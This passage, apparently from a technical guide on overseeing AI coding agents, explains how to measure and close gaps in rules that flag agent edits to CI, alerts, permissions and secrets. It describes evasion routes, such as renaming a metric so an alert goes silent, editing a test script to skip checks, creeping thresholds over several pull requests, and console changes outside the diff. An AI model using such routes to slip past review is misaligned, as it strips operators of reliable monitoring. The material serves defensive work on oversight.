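### Keeping some cases hidden

If the person who writes the rules can see every seed, the rules will soon catch those seeds and perhaps little else. In the Apollo trial, Anthropic received one set of successful attacks and used it to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Testing on only the first set couldn't have shown whether the improvement carried over to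 new attacks.

A small team can do something similar by asking a colleague to write half of the seeds and store them outside the repository, where neither the rule's author nor the agents can read them. Once the author has seen which hidden seeds the rule missed, those seeds move to the visible set, and the colleague has to write replacements.

### Reporting the results by surface

The miss rate should come with an interval, because the number of seeds is usually small. The Wilson interval works well for small samples and for rates near zero. For a measured rate $\hat{p}$ from $n$ seeds, its two ends are

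$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. Suppose the invoice company hides 40 seeds for each watched surface and gets these invented results.

| Watched surface | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | 2 of 40 | 5% | 1% to 17% |
| Permissions | 4 of 40 | 10% | 4% to 23% |
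| CI configuration | 6 of 40 | 15% | 7% to 29% |
| Monitoring | 20 of 40 | 50% | 35% to 65% |
| All four | 32 of 160 | 20% | 15% to 27% |

The company can't tell from these numbers whether its rules for credentials are better than its rules for permissions, since the intervals overlap almost completely. Its rules for monitoring are clearly worse than the other three sets. The overall rate of 20% doesn't show this, and a different mix of planted seeds would have changed that rate.

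The formula treats every seed as independent. Ten versions of the same threshold edit are closer to one case than to ten, so the interval will be too narrow if the company counts them separately. Ji and colleagues had the same problem because one request could lead to several actions, so they calculated their intervals by resampling whole requests instead of single actions. A team can resample families of similar seeds in the same way.

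The company should first look at each of the 20 missed monitoring edits. If most of them lowered the level of log statements in ordinary source files, one new content rule might catch them, and replaying the 1,000 past pull requests again would show how many extra flags that rule would raise. After that, the company should repeat the test whenever the rules, the agent or the judge model changes.

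## Edits that change a watched setting without touching its file

The invented company's test step in `ci.yml` runs one script, `scripts/run-tests.sh`. Suppose an agent edits that script to skip the slow tests. CI now checks less, but `ci.yml` hasn't changed and no path rule covers `scripts/`. This is an indirect edit, one that changes how a watched setting behaves without changing the file on the watch list.

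Such edits are often innocent, and each of the main classes has an ordinary explanation. For example, the slow tests may have exceeded CI's time limit, or the agent may have tidied the script without knowing that CI uses it.

| What the agent edits | Effect on a watched surface | Ordinary reason |
|---|---|---|
| A script, build file, test or style-check setting that a CI job uses | The job does something different with the same access | Speeding up a slow build |
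| The version of a package that a job downloads | Different outside code runs in the job | A routine update |
| A shared settings file | Every file that inherits from it behaves differently | Removing duplication |
| Program code that produces a log entry or measurement | An alert receives different data, or none | Choosing a clearer name |

The last class is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the company's billing alert uses a measurement called `invoice_errors`, and an agent renames the measurement `billing_errors` in `invoice.py`. The alert's threshold in `alerts.yml` is still 1%, but Prometheus finds no data under the old name, so the alert never fires, however many invoices fail.

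Security standards already describe the first class. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, included poisoned pipeline execution in its 2022 list of the top ten CI risks. *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025), an entry in MITRE's widely used catalogue of attack techniques, separates direct changes to the CI configuration from indirect changes to files it refers to, such as makefiles, scripts, unit tests and linters (programs that check code for style problems and common mistakes). Both documents are about attackers, but a careless edit to the same files can have the same effect.

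A file's name or language doesn't show whether CI uses it. Gazzillo (2026) points out in *Defining Software Development Pipeline Code Attacks* that teams also write build and release automation in general-purpose languages such as Bash and Python. This code differs from the product's own code in how the team uses it. Of two Python files in a `tools/` folder, one may be part of the product while the other runs at every release.

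### Tracing what each CI job uses

The main remedy is to build the watch list from the CI jobs themselves.

1. List every job in every workflow file, including jobs that run only on a schedule or at a release. Record which secrets each job receives and what its token can change.
2. Read each job's steps and follow every reference to another file. A job can call shell commands, reusable workflows and actions, which are packaged steps. As Fares and colleagues explain, an action may be in the same repository (`./.github/actions/my-action`) or in another one (`owner/repo@version`).
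3. Run each job under a file tracer, a program that records which files other programs open. Start the trace after CI has copied the repository, or every file may appear to be in use.
4. Discard files that don't belong to the repository, such as system libraries. Keep a separate list of outside packages and actions.
5. Label each remaining file with the jobs that use it and the access those jobs have.
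6. Repeat the process regularly, and whenever someone changes a workflow.

Step 3 catches files that step 2 misses, because a script can call another script whose name it works out only while running. *DynaCI* (2026), a tool that generates workflow files, uses the same technique. It runs a developer's usual commands under `strace`, a Linux tracer, and records the files they open. In one example, the developer supplies only `make ci`, and the trace shows that it reads `tests/test_requests.py`.

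A trace can list too many files. *A model and framework for reliable build systems* (2012) notes that programs routinely read more than they need, such as a whole database file to use one row. A linter may open every source file in the repository.

A trace can also miss dependencies, because it records only what one run loaded and omits packages that a program loads only in certain conditions. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own tracing. Combining several runs helps, especially if they include failed builds and a practice release. Some tracers also miss whole programs. *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* (2020) describes a method that substitutes a modified system library, and this method can't trace some programs, including most of those written in Go. Tracers that intercept system calls, such as `strace`, avoid that problem.

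Tracing also slows builds. In *Identifying Bugs in Make and JVM-Oriented Builds* (2020), builds took about twice as long on average under `strace`, so for most teams a nightly trace of the main branch is more practical than tracing every pull request.

A team can also state in advance which files a job may read, and investigate when it reads others. *Build Code is Still Code* (Pappas and Gazzillo, 2026) tests this on the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression library used in many Linux systems. The attackers hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data and altered the build to add the backdoor to the library. The paper's 177-line tool, Foreman, records which files each stage of a build reads. Given the rule that the compile stage must not read `tests/files/`, it warned about exactly the two files that held the malicious code.

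They already knew where the malicious files were when they wrote that rule, so the case shows that the method can work but not how often it would. The right rule is also hard to guess. If they had applied the same rule to the configuration stage, which legitimately reads the test files, Foreman would have raised dozens of false alarms.

### Which of the traced files to watch

Suppose the invoice company's repository has 400 files and a trace gives the following invented results. The last column shows how often a pull request that changes five files would touch at least one file in the set, if it picked its files at random. For a set of $k$ files, that chance is

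$$1 - \binom{400-k}{5} \Big/ \binom{400}{5}$$

| Set of files | Number | Share of repository | Five-file pull requests that touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the path list | 12 | 3% | 14% |
| Used by a job that has secrets or write access | 31 | 8% | 33% |
| Used by any job | 260 | 65% | 99.5% |

Watching all 260 files would flag almost every pull request. Watching only the 31 is much better, because code in these files can run with permission to change the repository, publish a release or use a secret, so a bad edit to one of them can do the most damage. The 33% figure is probably too high, since pull requests change program code more often than release scripts.

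The company should also keep its original 12 files, because some of them, such as `alerts.yml`, matter to the live system but may not be used by any CI job. The combined list has at most 43 files.

The group's size, 31 files, also depends on the jobs' permissions. If the test job's token gains write access, as in the invoice diff, every file that job uses joins the group, which could grow to more than 200. This growth gives the reviewer another way to see what the one-word edit does. Removing access that a job doesn't need shrinks the group. *Granite* (2025), a system for limiting the permissions of individual workflow steps, found that 46.3% of about 13,000 jobs in popular GitHub workflows had more access than they needed.

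Watching only the 31 files leaves out 229 others that only less powerful jobs use. These include most of the tests and `scripts/run-tests.sh`, so the list would miss the edit that skips the slow tests, which can hide a bug even though it can't expose a key. The company could add path rules for the few files that decide which tests run, and use content rules to look for deleted or skipped tests in the rest.

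It also misses files whose contents pass from one job to another. A job without secrets may build the invoice program from `invoice.py`, and a release job may then publish the result without ever opening that file. Watching every source file would again raise too many flags, so ordinary code review has to cover these cases.

### Comparing effective settings

An effective setting is the value that applies after a tool combines every file that contributes to it. Suppose the company generates three alert files from one shared template, and an agent lengthens the template's waiting time from five minutes to an hour. The diff shows one changed line in a file that may not be on the watch list. If the company generates the alert files from the old and new templates and runs its effect check on the results, it will find three loosened alerts.

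In GitHub Agentic Workflows, each `.lock.yml` file combines a workflow's source with any files it imports, so comparing the old and new versions of the lock file can reveal a change made in an imported file.

This method works only for settings that a tool can calculate in advance. If a job runs `scripts/run-tests.sh` and an agent edits that script, the calculated setting stays the same, so the method misses the edit. The organisation's default token permissions may not be in the repository at all. Each kind of setting also needs its own program to combine the files.

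Checking an alert's settings for changes doesn't catch a renamed measurement, because the settings stay the same. A simple test can catch it by starting the invoice program, listing the measurements the program reports, and failing if an alert refers to one that isn't there. To check that the measurement still counts the right thing, the test also has to submit a faulty invoice and see whether the number rises.

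### Running checks from the trusted branch

A pull request can't weaken a check that CI loads from the main branch. This works well for the scope and effect checks, which read the agent's changes as text and don't need to run them.

Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Poisoned Pipeline Execution (PPE)?* lists three places to keep CI configuration out of a contributor's reach: a protected branch, a separate repository, or the CI system's own settings. None of these is enough if the protected configuration runs a makefile, script or test from the pull request. Tests are harder to secure because they have to run the new code.

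The company could therefore start with a clean copy of the main branch and add only `invoice.py`, `test_invoice.py` and `requirements.txt` from the agent's version. The test command, its script and its settings would come from the main branch.

This arrangement will fail some legitimate changes, such as replacing the test framework. Running the checks with both the agent's test script and the trusted one makes the result easier to interpret. If the code passes only with the agent's script, the reviewer knows that the edit to the script made the difference.

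The test job still runs the agent's program code, so it shouldn't have secrets or write access. If a reviewer approves a bad edit to `scripts/run-tests.sh` and it is merged, that version becomes the trusted one for the next pull request.

### Judging several small changes together

Agents can loosen a setting gradually over several pull requests. Suppose three tasks, a month apart, raise the billing alert's threshold from 1% to 2%, then to 3%, then to 5%. Each reviewer sees a small change with a plausible reason, and nobody decides that the company can tolerate errors in 5% of its invoices.

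To catch this, the team can save a baseline of its effective settings whenever someone reviews them in full, and compare the current settings with it every month:

$$\Delta^{+}_{total} = P_{now} \setminus P_{baseline}$$

Here $P$ is the set of things a setting permits, as in the effect check for a single edit. In the example, the three edits newly allow error rates in (1, 2], (2, 3] and (3, 5] without an alert. The monthly comparison reports the combined range, (1, 5].

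It can also catch pairs of edits that are harmless separately. One pull request might add an unused script, and a later one might make the release job run it. A team can catch such a pair sooner by repeating the trace after any workflow change and reviewing every file it adds to the 31.

The drawback is that the scope check doesn't work on the total, because no single task accounts for all of it. A month of legitimate work may also produce a long list. Someone responsible for the setting has to decide whether the result is acceptable, perhaps weeks after the first change took effect.

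### Limiting what a job can reach

Run-time limits apply whatever the diff contains. MITRE and Palo Alto Networks both recommend running unreviewed code on isolated machines that can't reach secrets. If an agent edits a script that runs on one of these machines, the script has no secrets to expose.

According to GitHub, Agentic Workflows also has a firewall that lets the agent contact only listed domains. A team can restrict its own test jobs in the same way, with a short list of permitted sites and a read-only token.

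*Granite* narrows access further by enforcing permissions for each step of a job. A step that only reads code then can't use the write access that a later step needs. The average slowdown ranged from 1.9% to 8.5%, depending on the type of step. It protects only the code repository, so a team would still need other limits for cloud accounts and network access.

Packages need limits too, since their code can run during installation. In October, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of a package firewall that sits between CI machines or coding agents and the sites they download packages from. It can block packages with known malware and impose a waiting period on new releases. It's available to customers on GitHub's Enterprise Cloud plan, who have to configure each machine to use it.

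Restricting a secret to an approved workflow may not protect it from indirect edits. In its March security roadmap, GitHub (2026) announced plans to let secrets be tied to a particular branch, environment or workflow, so that an unexpected workflow wouldn't receive them. But if an agent edits a script that the approved workflow calls, the workflow is still approved and could pass the secret to the edited script. Tying the secret to the main branch as well would prevent this until the edit is merged.

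Run-time limits also can't remove access that a job needs for its work, such as a release job's right to publish. Nor do they ensure that test results are trustworthy, since a fully isolated job can skip half the tests and report success. Someone also has to write the limits correctly, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* found that none of the enforcement mechanisms it reviewed dealt with mistakes in the policy.

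### Changes that never appear in a diff

An agent with the right access can change settings through a web console or an API. Outside companies can also change code that a CI job downloads. Neither kind of change appears in the pull request, so the team has to check the logs for it.

| Change | Log that should show it |
|---|---|
| Turning off branch protection or widening the default token | GitHub's audit log |
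| Replacing a stored secret | GitHub's audit log, which records the event but not the value |
| Editing a cloud access policy | The cloud provider's activity log, such as CloudTrail on AWS |
| Silencing an alert | The monitoring tool's change history or API log |
| Moving an action's version label to different code | The CI run log, which records the exact commit the job downloaded |

These logs are useful only if someone keeps and reads them. OWASP lists insufficient logging and visibility as a separate risk. If an agent works through an engineer's account, the logs will show the engineer's name, so each agent needs its own account. The agent's session log can then show which task led to the change.

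It is better to withhold this access where possible. One of GitHub's example configurations lets the agent search code and read issues but blocks the tool for changing branch protection. Secrets need particular care because, when GitHub published its roadmap, write access to a repository also included the right to manage its secrets. The company planned to separate the two.

The team can also export its console settings every night to a repository that the agent can't edit. A change in the console then produces an ordinary diff, and the effect check can compare the two versions. A setting that someone changes at noon and restores an hour later won't appear in the diff, so the exports can't replace the logs.

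Downloaded code is risky because its contents can change while its name stays the same. In the Codecov attack, which Gazzillo describes, attackers altered a test-coverage tool that many companies' CI jobs downloaded automatically. They collected thousands of credentials without opening a pull request. Actions are similarly vulnerable because a label such as `v3` can later point to different code. Naming an exact commit prevents this for the action itself, but any other actions it uses may still change.

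GitHub's roadmap included a lock section in workflow files that would record the exact commit of every action, including those that other actions call, so that updates would appear in a diff. In February, GitHub (2026) also began letting users on all its plans restrict which actions and reusable workflows can run. This restriction keeps out unknown actions but doesn't detect a change to one the team has already approved.

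### What the missing detection rates mean

None of these studies reports how often a check catches indirect edits by coding agents. Pappas and Gazzillo tested one attack carried out by people. Soualhi and Suleiman counted relevant edits without testing a detector. In their larger dataset, 979 agent pull requests mixed program code with infrastructure, and 20.33% of those (about 199) changed automation scripts. The ones that changed scripts were 0.9% of all agent pull requests in the dataset.

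The true share of pull requests that could change CI indirectly is probably much higher, because the count covers shell scripts in folders such as `scripts/` and `tools/` but leaves out tests, Python scripts and pull requests that changed only infrastructure. Most of the edits were presumably legitimate. Reviewers did pay attention to scripts in the matched sample. Pull requests that changed them averaged 3.11 rounds of outside review, compared with 2.22 for those that changed CI files.

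A miss rate measured only on direct edits will therefore be too low if the rules handle indirect edits badly. Let $q$ be the share of environment-targeting changes that are indirect, and let $m_d$ and $m_i$ be the miss rates for direct and indirect edits. The overall miss rate is

$$m = (1-q)\,m_d + q\,m_i$$

The invoice company's invented test gave a miss rate of 20%. If a quarter of the real changes were indirect and the rules missed 90% of those, the overall rate would be

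$$0.75 \times 0.20 + 0.25 \times 0.90 = 0.375$$

Nobody has published good values for $q$ or $m_i$, so a team can't correct its figure this way. It can instead plant indirect edits of each class in its own tests, each with a harmless counterpart, and report the miss rate for those edits separately. It would also need to remeasure the false-alarm rate, because the 7.1% of agent pull requests that touch CI files doesn't include those that change only the scripts and build files on the longer list.
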